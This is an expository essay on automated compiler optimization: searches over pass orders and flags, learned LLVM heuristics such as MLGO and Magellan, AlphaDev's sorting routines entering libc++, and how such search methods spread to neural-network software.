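Most software is written in general-purpose languages such as C and C++, which have no separate schedule like Halide's for a search to change. The compiler decides how to optimize the program, but many of its decisions can be adjusted. Flags turn individual optimizations on or off and set their limits. The pass order is the order in which the compiler runs its phases, called passes. Built-in rules of thumb, called heuristics, guide individual choices, such as whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which is known as inlining.

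Most programmers choose only a preset, such as -O3 for speed, or -Os or -Oz for small code. In *CompilerGym*, Cummins, Wasti and colleagues (2021) counted 502 adjustable options in GCC 11.2, with about 10^4461 possible combinations.

The number of pass orders also grows quickly. A compiler with 50 passes has 50^10, or about 10^17, possible sequences of ten passes. Testing one per second would take roughly three billion years. LLVM's search space is larger, since CompilerGym allows sequences of any length drawn from 124 LLVM passes, with repeats.

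*AutoPhase* (Haj-Ali, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the order of passes can matter. Its example program divides every number in a list by the list's magnitude, the square root of the sum of the squares. The program calls a function to recalculate the magnitude for each number, so a list of 1,000 numbers takes a million multiplications. One compiler pass finds calculations that give the same result each time around a loop and moves them ahead of it. If this pass runs first, it moves the function call, and the program calculates the magnitude once, with 1,000 multiplications. If inlining runs first, it replaces the call with the function's code, which begins by setting a running total to zero. That instruction has to run each time around the loop, because the total would otherwise start from a leftover value. The pass can't move it, so the summation stays in the loop and the program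 still needs a million multiplications.

### Searching separately for each program

In *Optimizing for reduced code space using genetic algorithms*, Cooper, Schielke and Subramanian (1999) used a genetic algorithm to search for pass orders that make code smaller. They focused on embedded systems, whose manufacturers often compile a program once and burn it into read-only memory. Designers of such systems will accept much longer compile times to save space. Halide's first autoscheduler later used a genetic algorithm too.

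Cummins and colleagues also tried to reduce code size, using a genetic algorithm to choose GCC's flags. They allowed 1,000 compilations for each program in CHStone, a small benchmark collection. On average, the code from -Os was 1.27 times as large as the code the genetic algorithm found. The ratio was 1.21 for random settings and only 1.04 for hill climbing. Hill climbing changed only a few of the 502 settings at a time, so 1,000 steps probably didn't take it far from where it started.

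OpenTuner, which Ansel and colleagues introduced in 2014, runs several search methods and gives more trials to those that have been doing well. According to Haj-Ali and colleagues, it chose which compiler passes to use but didn't consider their order or use a pass twice. Cummins and colleagues connected it to their own LLVM pass-ordering task and compared it with four other methods. Each method had one hour for each of the 23 programs in cBench, with separate searches for size and speed.

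| Search method | Size of -Oz code ÷ size of code found | Speed (-O3 = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nevergrad, another mixture of methods | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Random search | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| LaMCTS, a tree search | 1.27 | 1.05 |
| Greedy search | 1.27 | 1.06 |
| OpenTuner | 1.10 | 0.82 |

The best method made the machine code about 24% smaller than -Oz, and in the other searches it made programs 9% faster than -O3. Random search came close on both measures, so for these programs most of the gain came from trying many pass orders rather than from choosing them cleverly. OpenTuner's code was 18% slower than -O3's.

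### Predicting an order from the program

An hour of searching per program is too long for most programmers, so researchers have tried to use results from some programs to predict what will work on others. Milepost GCC, which Fursin and colleagues described in 2011, analyzes a program without running it and predicts which passes to apply. Haj-Ali and colleagues write that Milepost GCC cut the running time of the MiBench programs by 11% compared with -O3 on a configurable processor called ARC.

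AutoPhase uses reinforcement learning to choose compiler passes for high-level synthesis, which turns C programs into hardware designs. At each step, a neural network receives a description of the program, the passes applied so far, or both, and picks the next pass. The reward is the resulting improvement in the circuit's speed. An earlier version (Haj-Ali, Huang and colleagues, *AutoPhase*, 2019) improved circuit performance by 16% over -O3, and the 2020 version improved it by 28% on nine benchmarks. These percentages don't measure how much faster the same programs would run on an ordinary processor.

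The 2020 network was trained on 100 randomly generated programs, and Haj-Ali and colleagues report promising results on 12,874 other random programs. Cummins and colleagues recreated the setup to optimize code size, with 45 passes per program, and trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms on programs from Csmith, a generator of random C code. They tested the trained algorithms on new Csmith programs and on 13 other program collections.

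| Test programs | Instructions with -Oz ÷ instructions with the best of the four algorithms on Csmith |
| --- | --- |
| New Csmith programs | 1.245 |
| CHStone | 1.014 |
| Linux kernel | 0.995 |
| cBench | 0.964 |
| TensorFlow (neural-network software) | 0.933 |
| BLAS | 0.906 |
| llvm-stress (another random generator) | 0.097 |

Outside Csmith, the CHStone result was the only one in which any of the four algorithms beat -Oz. On llvm-stress, the learned orders left about ten times as many instructions as -Oz did.

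In the direct searches, Cummins and colleagues found that the best setting differed for every program and depended on whether the goal was size or speed. This fits the magnitude example, where moving the loop pass ahead of inlining helps enormously. The same change does nothing for a program without such a loop, and it may spoil some other optimization. Random programs are unlikely to contain the same combinations as real ones, a problem that also affected Halide's learned cost model on video programs.

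### MLGO: learned decisions inside LLVM

Trofin, Lin and colleagues at Google (2021) describe the same difficulty in *MLGO*, writing that compilers have long had adjustable parameters but that values tuned for one target don't carry over well to another. They replaced only the LLVM heuristic that decides which calls to inline when the goal is small code, and left the flags and the pass order unchanged.

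Inlining can make a program larger or smaller. Suppose a 100-byte function calls a 40-byte helper, and inlining the helper makes the caller 130 bytes long. If other functions still need the helper, the program has grown by 30 bytes. If nothing else calls it, the compiler can delete it, and the program is 10 bytes smaller. Inlining can also let later passes simplify the copied code, so the final effect is hard to predict.

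MLGO's neural network takes 11 numbers about each call, such as how many other places call the same function and how many of the arguments are constants, and outputs yes or no to inlining it. Trofin and colleagues first trained the network to imitate LLVM's existing heuristic, then improved it by reinforcement learning on more than 28,000 modules from a Google search program. LLVM makes inlining decisions before it produces machine code, so the number of bytes each decision will save is not yet known. The team therefore rewarded all the decisions in a module together, based on the module's final size.

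The network made the search program's code 4.95% smaller than -Oz did, after about 12 hours of training with 100 parallel compilation jobs. A deeper network, trained by trying random changes to all its weights at once, reached 5.94%, but training it took about 150 hours with 488 jobs, or about 60 times as much computing. Both networks also reduced the size of other programs, and still did so on versions from four months later, though somewhat less.

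A second learned heuristic aims for speed by choosing which variable to move to memory when all the registers are full. A poor choice adds loads and stores. Qian and Trofin (2022), in *MLGO*, a post on Google's research blog, describe a network that learned to make this choice from the number of extra loads and stores rather than from timings. With this network, a group of large data-center programs handled 0.3 to 1.5% more queries per second.

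Google uses both networks in its products. Qian and Trofin report a 6.3% size reduction for C++ code in Fuchsia, an operating system for small devices. In the slides *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, Trofin also lists Chrome on Android, since mid-2022, and cloud software that has to fit in a fixed boot partition. According to the same slides, the register network is used for Search and the Bigtable database. Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues mention size savings of "up to 20%" in a 2022 panel, *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*. That figure must come from an exceptional program, because Qian and Trofin's post gives a typical range of 3 to 7%.

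LLVM's public code includes both heuristics, but in the 2021 design, people outside Google got the handwritten inliner unless they built LLVM with the learned model and enabled it.

### Noise, compile time and repeatable builds

MLGO started with code size because size is easy to measure and comes out the same every time. Measuring speed requires running the program. Cummins and colleagues found that counting a program's instructions took 0.4 milliseconds on average on the machines they used, while timing it took 614 milliseconds. They also had to repeat the timings, using the median of three runs during a search and of 30 for the final results.

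Many of the remaining gains are about as small as the measurement errors. In *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a discussion on LLVM's developer forum, a user compared seven versions of LLVM's C compiler and found that recent ones produced slower code for several programs. One reply warned that measurement bias could explain differences of up to 0.5%. The lower end of the register network's gain, 0.3%, is within that range. Google can confirm such a gain by monitoring large services for months, which a programmer with one laptop cannot do. The effort is worthwhile for Google because it runs so many servers.

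Compile time and the need for repeatable builds are also obstacles. Developers expect identical output from identical input, which allows a build system to skip unchanged files. A compiler that searched or learned during each build would be slow and could produce different code each time. Trofin and colleagues therefore finish training the network before building it into the compiler, where it adds about 1% to total compile time. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) adds that some optimizations need close interaction between the model and the compiler's internal data, which makes the software less modular and sometimes slower.

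### Language models that choose passes or write heuristics

Language models now do three jobs in compilation. Some, such as SuperCoder, write the optimized code themselves. Others, such as Meta's LLM Compiler (2024), help choose pass orders for an existing compiler. A third group rewrites the compiler's heuristics. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) took this approach with LLVM in *Magellan*. They argue that it saves work because programmers can reuse the new heuristic on every program, whereas a pass order usually has to be generated for each one.

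In Magellan, Google's Gemini models edit marked regions of a C++ source file but leave the important numbers unset. An autotuner fills in the numbers, the system rebuilds LLVM and compiles a large program with it, and an evolutionary search selects which heuristics Gemini should modify next. Over 65% of candidates were invalid when Gemini also had to choose the numbers, compared with 13% when the autotuner chose them.

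Magellan's first task was again inlining for size, starting from a heuristic that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, without the autotuner, it had produced a heuristic that made a Google search program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's handwritten one did. The reduction reached only 4.27% when Magellan was limited to 38 measurements that LLVM already prepared for neural networks. Across more than ten production programs, the new heuristic reduced size by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the MLGO neural network then in use, which was about two years old. The new heuristic is 143 lines of readable code, compared with 2,115 lines for LLVM's version, which also has to handle speed. One of the new heuristic's main rules is to inline functions that have only one caller, since the original can then be removed.

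Improving speed was much harder. The test program was LLVM's own C compiler, built with -O3, optimization across source files, and a profile of which code runs most often. Starting from scratch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's best heuristic left the program 2.4% slower than LLVM's existing heuristic did, and Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat the existing one after about a week. When Chen and colleagues started Gemini 3 Pro from the older model's best attempt, it produced a heuristic that made the program 0.61% faster. That margin is barely above the 0.5% in the forum warning and comes from one program, so the result needs repeating on other software. For register allocation, Magellan ended up giving every variable the same priority, and came within 0.15% of LLVM's elaborate rules. Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on XLA, a compiler for neural networks.

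The three jobs carry different risks of wrong code. LLVM checks whether it may legally inline a call before it consults the heuristic, so a bad heuristic can make a program large or slow but can't change its results. Halide's schedules have much the same protection. Choosing a pass order is also safe as long as every pass is correct, but compilers have bugs. CompilerGym therefore uses differential testing, which runs the compiled programs and compares their outputs, along with tools that detect memory errors. It also repeats compilations to check that the result is the same. This revealed an LLVM pass whose output changed from run to run because it sorted parts of the program by their memory addresses. Cummins and colleagues removed that pass from CompilerGym.

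A language model that writes the final code has no such protection. Its users have to rely on tests or a separate proof, and Chen and colleagues note that this work has mostly been limited to fairly small kernels.

### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, half seriously, that advances in compiler optimization double the speed of programs every 18 years. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) explains the reasoning. If typical programs run about four times as fast when compiled with optimization as without it, then optimization research has doubled their speed twice. Over about 36 years of research, that is one doubling every 18 years, or about 4% per year. Proebsting chose the 4 and the 36 to produce a number that resembled Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months.

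Scott ran the experiment on a 600 MHz Alpha workstation with the SPEC95 benchmarks. Optimization made the eight integer programs 3.3 times as fast on average, and the nine floating-point programs, which do mostly scientific arithmetic, 8.1 times as fast. Scott dates the start of compiler research to 1955. Spread over the following 45 years, these gains amount to a doubling of speed about every 26 years for the integer programs and every 15 for the floating-point programs, though Scott gives 16 for the second figure. Hardware was improving by about 60% per year at the time.

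The ratios are rough. The C compiler still did some optimization with optimization switched off, so the integer ratio understates the total gain from compilers. For the floating-point programs, the unoptimized code came from GNU's Fortran compiler, while the optimized results were the manufacturer's best published ones, so part of that ratio may be a difference between two compilers. Proebsting concluded that researchers should work on making programmers more productive instead. Scott also quotes Bill Pugh's reply that nobody will give up an available speedup of 3.3.

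The blog post *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) gives a more direct test by comparing LLVM 2.7, from 2010, with LLVM 11, from 2020, on the same machine, using a library that processes 3D models. Under Proebsting's law, the newer compiler's code should be about 1.5 times as fast. Most of it was 10 to 20% faster, and a few routines were slightly slower. The newer compiler also took about twice as long to produce optimized builds. At this pace, doubling the code's speed would take around 50 years, but the library had already been carefully tuned by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

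The best one-hour search in CompilerGym made programs 9% faster than -O3. Compiler writers would need a little over two years to gain as much under Proebsting's law, or six or seven years at the blog post's pace. But the search has to be repeated for every program, while everyone who installs a new compiler gets its improvements.

An average rate can also hide large differences between programs. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* compared LLVM 20 with LLVM 22 on SPEC CPU 2026, a new benchmark collection. It found that most programs gained little, but a few more than doubled in speed, enough to raise the overall score.

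## AlphaDev: sorting routines that entered LLVM's C++ library

AlphaDev, a system built at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, produced short sorting routines that were added to libc++, the LLVM project's C++ library. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, focused on sorting three, four or five numbers. A program that sorts a long list usually splits it into smaller and smaller pieces and calls one of these routines on the smallest, so a single large sort can call them thousands of times.

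### Sorting networks

A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons. Each comparator looks at two positions in the list and swaps their numbers if the larger one comes first. For three numbers A, B and C, three comparators are enough:

1. Compare the second and third positions.
2. Compare the first and third.
3. Compare the first and second.

If the list starts as 5, 7, 2, the first comparator turns it into 5, 2, 7. The next one changes nothing, and the last produces 2, 5, 7.

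The order of the comparisons never depends on the numbers, so a program can follow a network without any jumps. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, show how to write a comparator in four x86 instructions. The program copies one number so that it won't be lost, compares the two, and uses two conditional moves to put them in order. It also needs one instruction to load each number from memory and another to store it. Sorting three numbers with three comparators therefore takes 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 instructions. The smallest networks for four and five numbers have five and nine comparators, which gives 28 and 46 instructions. These three counts were the human benchmarks for AlphaDev.

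### The assembly game

STOKE edits a complete program, whereas AlphaDev starts with an empty one. Mankowitz and colleagues set up the search as a single-player game in which each move appends one x86 instruction. Before each move, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after running it on a set of test inputs. The game ends after a limited number of moves.

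The reward combines correctness with speed. The system scores correctness by running the program on the test inputs and comparing the results with the sorted lists. It scores speed by penalizing either the number of instructions or the measured running time (latency). The researchers also ruled out illegal and redundant moves. For example, the program must read memory locations in order and can't make two comparisons in a row.

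Tests can prove that a fixed-length sorting routine is correct. A program that only compares and moves numbers treats 3, 8 and 20 the same way as 1, 2 and 3, so only their order matters. Counting ties, three numbers can come in 13 orders, four in 75 and five in 541, and AlphaDev can test them all.

Eight numbers have 545,835 possible orders, counting ties, which is too many to test for every candidate program. For sorting networks, the zero-one principle reduces this to 256 tests, because a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list. But Mankowitz and colleagues found that the principle fails for programs made of separate comparisons and conditional moves. Their counterexample has 26 instructions and sorts every list of four zeros and ones, but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1. They restored the principle by restricting when a program may use a conditional move. A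 variant of AlphaDev then found programs shorter than the human benchmarks by three instructions for six numbers, two for seven and one for eight. That variant also learned from correct but longer programs, whereas the main system started without examples.

### Tree search and the two value heads

AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing chess, shogi and Go. AlphaDev's neural network takes the current state of the game and outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next instruction, and a value, which estimates the reward still to come.

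AlphaDev uses these predictions in a Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each instruction, it simulates many ways of continuing the program. At first it mostly follows the policy, but it gives more weight to the predicted values as it explores a branch further. It then picks the next instruction with probability proportional to how often the search tried it. Training adjusts the policy to match those frequencies, so later searches spend less time on unpromising instructions.

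One part of the network processes the instructions with a transformer, the design behind today's language models, and another processes the contents of registers and memory. The network also has two value heads, which are separate outputs for correctness and latency. The researchers trained the latency head on measured running times, and two heads worked substantially better than one when they optimized for real latency. Like Halide's learned cost model, the latency head predicts running time, so AlphaDev needed measured times for less than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

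Those measurements were difficult because other activity on the machine can easily disturb a routine that runs for a few nanoseconds. Each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs, and the system collected 1,000 measurements across ten machines. It kept the fifth percentile, close to the fastest result, because interference nearly always makes a program slower. The researchers used 100 machines for the final comparisons.

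Training used up to 16 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for neural networks. Up to 512 copies of the player generated games on the newer TPU v4. The longest training run took two days.

### The swap move

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three elements has 17 instructions, one fewer than the benchmark. What Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move removes the extra instruction. After the first comparator has run, B is no larger than C, and the table shows what the rest of the program then puts in each position.

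| Position | Ordinary network | AlphaDev | Result for A = 5, B = 2, C = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) | 2 |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) | 5 |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) | 7 |

C can't be smaller than B, so leaving C out of the first formula doesn't change the answer. The shortcut would fail without the first comparator. For the original list 5, 7, 2, for example, min(A, B) is 5, but the smallest number is 2.

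The published program saves an instruction by avoiding a copy. In the ordinary network, the last comparator finds both the minimum and the maximum of B and min(A, C). A conditional move overwrites its destination, so the program must first copy one of the two numbers. AlphaDev's program still has the original A in another register and compares that with B instead. If A is larger, B replaces it as the smallest number, and min(A, C) is already the middle one. Otherwise, A is the smallest and B becomes the middle number. In the example, the register that held A changes from 5 to 2, while the register for the middle number already contains 5.

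A second discovery, the copy move, applies to part of a network for eight numbers where an ordinary program computes max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparisons guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so the program can leave D out, which again saves one instruction.

### Results for fixed and variable sorts

Mankowitz and colleagues also trained AlphaDev on variable sorts, which accept any list up to a given length. They searched separately for short and for fast versions of these sorts, so the last two columns below describe different programs.

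| Routine | Human benchmark (instructions) | AlphaDev, shortest (instructions) | AlphaDev, fastest (reduction in running time) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
| Sort up to 3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The researchers used brute force to show that no program in their search space sorts three numbers in fewer than 17 instructions. The search took more than three days, even with rules for skipping hopeless candidates, and was infeasible for four numbers.

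The human benchmark for variable sorts checks the length of the list and then jumps to the sorting network for that length. AlphaDev found a different program for lists of up to four numbers. If there are more than two, it sorts the first three immediately. It then checks for a fourth and, if there is one, inserts it with a simplified routine that relies on the first three being in order.

Sharing code between list lengths cut the instruction counts by a third to almost a half, but the fastest programs saved only 4 to 6% of the running time. A program's length doesn't reliably predict its speed once it contains jumps. Among programs that sort a fixed number of items, longer ones were almost always slower, with correlations between length and latency of 0.98 to 1.00. The correlation disappeared for programs that sort up to four items, and was −0.68 for those that sort up to five, so longer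 programs there tended to be faster.

### VarInt, a competition problem and hashing

The largest gain was in a different task, decoding VarInt, which stores whole numbers in as few bytes as possible and is used in Google's Protocol Buffers data format. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one continuation bit, which is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 becomes the bytes 10101100 and 00000010. To decode it, a program drops the continuation bits, leaving 0101100 and 0000010, which stand for 44 and 2. The second byte counts in units of 128, so the result is 2 × 128 + 44 = 300.

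The human benchmark for decoding uses jumps. AlphaDev found a version without jumps that was about three times as fast on single values, with 27 instructions instead of 31. Normally one instruction tests the continuation bit and another clears it. AlphaDev's version instead adds a negative number, −128 for the first byte, which clears the bit and sets a processor flag if the bit was 1. The evidence that it is correct is weaker than for the fixed sorts, because the researchers tested decoding on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses.

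AlphaDev also solved a problem from a programming competition. Its fastest solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12% less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, a post on DeepMind's website (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), reports that AlphaDev found a hashing function that was 30% faster for keys of 9 to 16 bytes. Hashing turns a key, such as a user name, into a number that a program uses to look up the associated data. Google released the function in 2023 in Abseil, a public C++ library.

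### Random search with the same resources

To test whether reinforcement learning was necessary, Mankowitz and colleagues built AlphaDev-S, a version of STOKE's random search adapted to sorting. It used the same instructions and correctness tests as AlphaDev and had at least as much computing power and time. Timing every program it tried would have been too slow, so AlphaDev-S searched for short programs, and the researchers timed the correct ones at the end.

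Starting from an empty program, AlphaDev-S didn't find the shortest fixed sorts or any correct variable sorts. When it started from a good sorting program, it matched the length of AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five numbers with less computation, but AlphaDev still found faster variable sorts. The researchers suggest that small random edits kept AlphaDev-S close to its starting point.

On the variable sorts, AlphaDev-S explored up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev at most 12 million. The difference in computation was smaller than these counts suggest, because AlphaDev runs a neural network many times for each program, while an edit in AlphaDev-S takes little computation. It is fairer to compare them by total computation, and AlphaDev found faster variable sorts without using more of it.

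### The patch to libc++

In January 2022, more than a year before the *Nature* paper appeared, Gelmi (2022) proposed adding the new sorts to libc++ in the patch *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. At first the patch applied only to integers. One reviewer asked why, since floating-point numbers seemed likely to benefit too. The published version included them.

Another reviewer had noticed poor benchmark results for lists of four. O'Dwyer (2022), replying in the same review after only a quick look at the code, had noticed them too but thought it reasonable to give up some speed on such tiny lists for more speed on large ones. In benchmarks published later, the new sort of four was much faster than the old one, so Gelmi's team had presumably improved it in the meantime.

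The library contains C++ code rather than AlphaDev's assembly. The researchers worked out what the assembly did and rewrote it by hand in C++, so the compiler makes the final choice of instructions. For sorting five numbers, they used a 43-instruction version instead of the shortest, which had 42, because the longer one led to faster C++.

The paper reports improvements of up to 70% for lists of five elements and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000. Its supplementary tables cover nine combinations of three processors and three types of number. Four of these appear below, with the reduction in running time compared with the old library code.

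| Processor and type of number | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | 16 items | 262,144 items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARMv8, 32-bit integers | 51% | 58% | 61% | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Intel Skylake, 32-bit integers | 55% | 64% | 71% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| AMD Zen 2, 64-bit integers | 60% | 70% | 74% | 10.8% | 2.8% |
| Intel Skylake, floating-point | 61% | 69% | 71% | 2.1% slower | 1.2% slower |

The 1.7% speedup was for 32-bit integers on ARM. The median of the nine results was about 1%, and the new code made large floating-point sorts slightly slower on Skylake.

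Amdahl's law explains why the gain shrinks. On the ARM processor, the short sorts took 51 to 61% less time, but the whole sort took only 1.7% less. If the short sorts gained as much inside a large sort as they did alone, they accounted for only about 3% of the large sort's running time. The remaining time was mostly spent splitting the list into smaller pieces, which the patch didn't change.

### How much came from the new move

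The old library code used jumps. The patch introduced branchless sorting, which programmers already knew how to write, and added the swap move. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both changes for the speedup.

The sort of four helps to separate the effect of the branchless network from that of the swap move. LLVM's code for it is an ordinary network of five comparators without the swap move, which is consistent with AlphaDev's failure to beat the 28-instruction benchmark. It still took 57 to 75% less time than the old code across the nine combinations, while the sort of three, which uses the swap move, took 49 to 67% less. A branchless network alone was therefore enough for gains of this size.

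Ullrich and Hack more directly compared routines for sorting three numbers. They wrote a C++ version with ordinary swaps, which the compiler turned into 18 instructions without jumps, the same number as the human benchmark. AlphaDev's routine uses the new move and has 17 instructions, but it was no faster in their test, taking 6.7 milliseconds to the C++ version's 6.6. A version with jumps took 27.7 milliseconds.

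That result makes sense, because the removed instruction is a copy between registers. Modern x86 processors can handle such a copy by updating their record of which register holds which number, without using an arithmetic unit. The copy still has to be decoded and takes up space in the instruction cache, so removing it might help in other circumstances.

The swap move survived a later rewrite of the library's sorting code. LLVM's developers first withdrew the rewrite because it seemed to slow down small sorts. In October 2024, Klauser (2024), in *Reapply "[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit"*, restored it because the rewrite corrected an earlier slowdown on larger sorts. The code keeps the swap move in a separate function, which the sort of three calls once and the sort of five calls three times. Each call in the sort of five saves one instruction, which accounts for the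 difference between the 46-instruction benchmark and the 43-instruction version. A copy of the file on codebrowser.dev, indexed in May 2026, still contained the function.

### Classical search on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack looked for the same kinds of routine without a neural network. Their program uses A*, a standard search method that always extends the partial solution that looks most promising. To find a routine that sorts three numbers, it starts with all six possible orders and applies each instruction to all of them. As a partial routine sorts these lists, some become identical, so the number of different lists left measures the routine's progress.

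This count guides the search. The program also discards any candidate that has overwritten the last copy of one of the numbers, and when several candidates have the same effect, it keeps only one. In its fastest setting, it drops a candidate that leaves more distinct lists than the best candidate one instruction shorter. This can eliminate some of the shortest sorting programs. For three numbers, it kept only 222 of the 5,602 shortest programs.

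They ran the search on a notebook and compared its times with those reported for AlphaDev.

| Method | Sort 3 | Sort 4 | Sort 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ullrich and Hack | 0.097 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |
| AlphaDev | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| AlphaDev-S, starting from a correct program | 0.4 seconds | 0.6 seconds | about 5.8 hours |

The notebook's search for a program that sorts five numbers was about 95 times as fast as AlphaDev's search on its TPUs. Both searches examined about six million programs, so the difference came from the time spent on each program.

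Ullrich and Hack's advantage came partly from solving an easier problem. They assumed that the numbers were already in registers, so their programs needed no loads or stores. They also designed the shortcuts specifically for sorting without jumps. AlphaDev's tree search could also handle variable sorts and VarInt, and it could optimize for measured latency. But the fixed sorts were the part that entered libc++, and a specialized classical search was enough for those. General-purpose methods did worse. STOKE failed to find the shortest sort of three, even when it started from a correct program, and several kinds of constraint solver and planning program could handle three numbers but not four.

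Ullrich and Hack also used classical search to prove a lower bound. In a two-week run without the risky shortcut, they found no 19-instruction program that sorts four numbers, so 20 is the minimum for their instruction set. Adding four loads and four stores gives 28, the length of both AlphaDev's program and the human benchmark. For three numbers, their minimum is 11, and adding three loads and three stores gives 17, the length of AlphaDev's program.

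The proof doesn't rule out a shorter program that uses more registers or other types of instruction. The size Ullrich and Hack give for the search space implies that programs had only one spare register, while AlphaDev's published routine for sorting four items uses two. They also mention that Cassio Neri has published shorter routines for sorting three items, using instructions outside AlphaDev's set.

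They also tested programs only on distinct numbers, and their argument that this was sufficient isn't quite right. The conditional moves they allowed do nothing when two numbers are equal, so a program could pass every test and still output a wrong number when the input contains a tie. The lower bound still holds, because a program that sorts every list must also sort lists without ties.

Finding all the shortest programs made it possible to look for the fastest one. Among the shortest programs for sorting three items, running times ranged from 5.8 to 10.9 milliseconds, so the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest. Length had predicted speed almost perfectly in AlphaDev's tests of fixed sorts, but those tests compared programs of different lengths. Length can't be used to predict which of two equally long programs is faster.

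Using different instructions made the programs faster still. Some x86 vector instructions calculate the minimum or maximum of two numbers directly, so a comparator needs only three instructions. An ordinary sorting network for five numbers that used them took 12.2 milliseconds, compared with 14.8 for the best program Ullrich and Hack found with conditional moves and 16.2 for AlphaDev's. Ullrich and Hack's search then found one that took 10.7 milliseconds. AlphaDev could not have found these programs because its designers had left the minimum and maximum instructions out of the game.

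## How search methods reached neural-network software

ATLAS and FFTW were built for scientific computing, and Halide for image processing. Some of the code they produced later ran in neural-network software (direct spillover), and engineers applied the same kinds of search to AI software (method spillover). The code mattered mostly before training moved to GPUs, but engineers still use the method.

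### ATLAS in early neural-network tools

Much of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer that turns 1,000 inputs into 500 outputs for a batch of 100 examples multiplies a 100 × 1,000 matrix by a 1,000 × 500 matrix, which takes 50 million multiplications. Training adds two more matrix products per batch, each with the same number of multiplications. A faster BLAS therefore speeds up both training and inference.

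NumPy, the Python library for numerical arrays, passes its matrix products to whichever BLAS library it was built with, and ATLAS was one option. Theano and Torch, two early neural-network tools, could also use ATLAS on ordinary processors. Caffe, an image-recognition framework that Yangqing Jia created at Berkeley, made ATLAS the default in its sample build file. Neural-network software thus benefited directly from ATLAS's automated search, but how much is hard to establish because users could switch to OpenBLAS or Intel's library without rewriting their networks.

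Image networks needed matrix routines too. Their convolution layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across an image, multiplying and adding at each position. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (Vasilache, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes a popular method that copies out the image data under each filter position, turning the whole layer into one large matrix multiplication. Many programmers chose it because almost every platform had a well-tuned matrix routine.

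ATLAS didn't run on GPUs, however, and in 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues showed that GPUs made it practical to train large image networks. By the end of 2014, many frameworks relied on NVIDIA's own GPU libraries for the heavy computation, using cuBLAS for matrices and, from 2014, cuDNN for neural-network layers. Caffe, which dates from 2013, could itself use GPUs, so ATLAS was only briefly its main library for large training runs.

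Vasilache and colleagues attribute cuDNN's decent speed on many problem sizes to heavy autotuning of the underlying cuBLAS code, though people often call NVIDIA's libraries hand-tuned. If they are right, the libraries that displaced ATLAS also got part of their speed from search.

### Fourier transforms for large filters

Fourier transforms offered another way to compute convolutions. After transforming an image and a filter, a program can multiply them number by number and transform the result back. Mathieu, Henaff and LeCun (2013), in *Fast Training of Convolutional Networks through FFTs*, compared the work for an image n pixels wide and a filter k pixels wide:

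direct method: (n − k + 1)² × k² operations

Fourier method: 4n² operations, plus the transforms

For a 32-pixel image and a 7-pixel filter, this gives 33,124 operations against 4,096. For a 16-pixel image and a 3-pixel filter, the figures are 1,764 and 1,024, a much smaller reduction to offset the operations needed for the transforms.

A network can use each transform in many convolutions. Suppose a layer has 96 input images per example, 256 outputs and a batch of 128 examples. It needs about 3.1 million convolutions (128 × 96 × 256), but only 36,864 transforms of inputs and filters and 32,768 transforms back, because each transformed image is reused with every filter that applies to it. Earlier networks had too few images and filters per layer for this reuse to save time.

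The table gives the time for one forward and backward pass through typical layers on an NVIDIA GTX Titan. CudaConv was Krizhevsky's GPU code.

| Filter width | Image width | Direct, Torch (ms) | Direct, CudaConv (ms) | Fourier (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 32 | 44 | 48 | 5 |
| 7 | 32 | 660 | 885 | 159 |
| 5 | 16 | 266 | 401 | 142 |
| 5 (more inputs) | 16 | 401 | 587 | 213 |
| 3 | 16 | 215 | 341 | 212 |

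The Fourier method's speed advantage over Torch almost disappeared with filters three pixels wide. A training step in a network built from all these layers took 867 milliseconds with the Fourier method and 1,756 with Torch's direct method.

Vasilache and colleagues at Facebook then compared a Fourier method with the first version of cuDNN on 8,232 layer configurations. For 3 × 3 filters, the Fourier method was usually slower, though it reached 1.84 times cuDNN's speed on the largest problems. Its highest speeds were 5.33 times cuDNN's for 5 × 5 filters and 23.54 times for 13 × 13 filters, which few networks used. A training pass through the convolution layers of AlexNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained in 2012, took 284 milliseconds with the Fourier method and 469 with cuDNN. But a newer version of Krizhevsky's direct convolution code took 307, so the Fourier method was only 8%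 faster than the best alternative.

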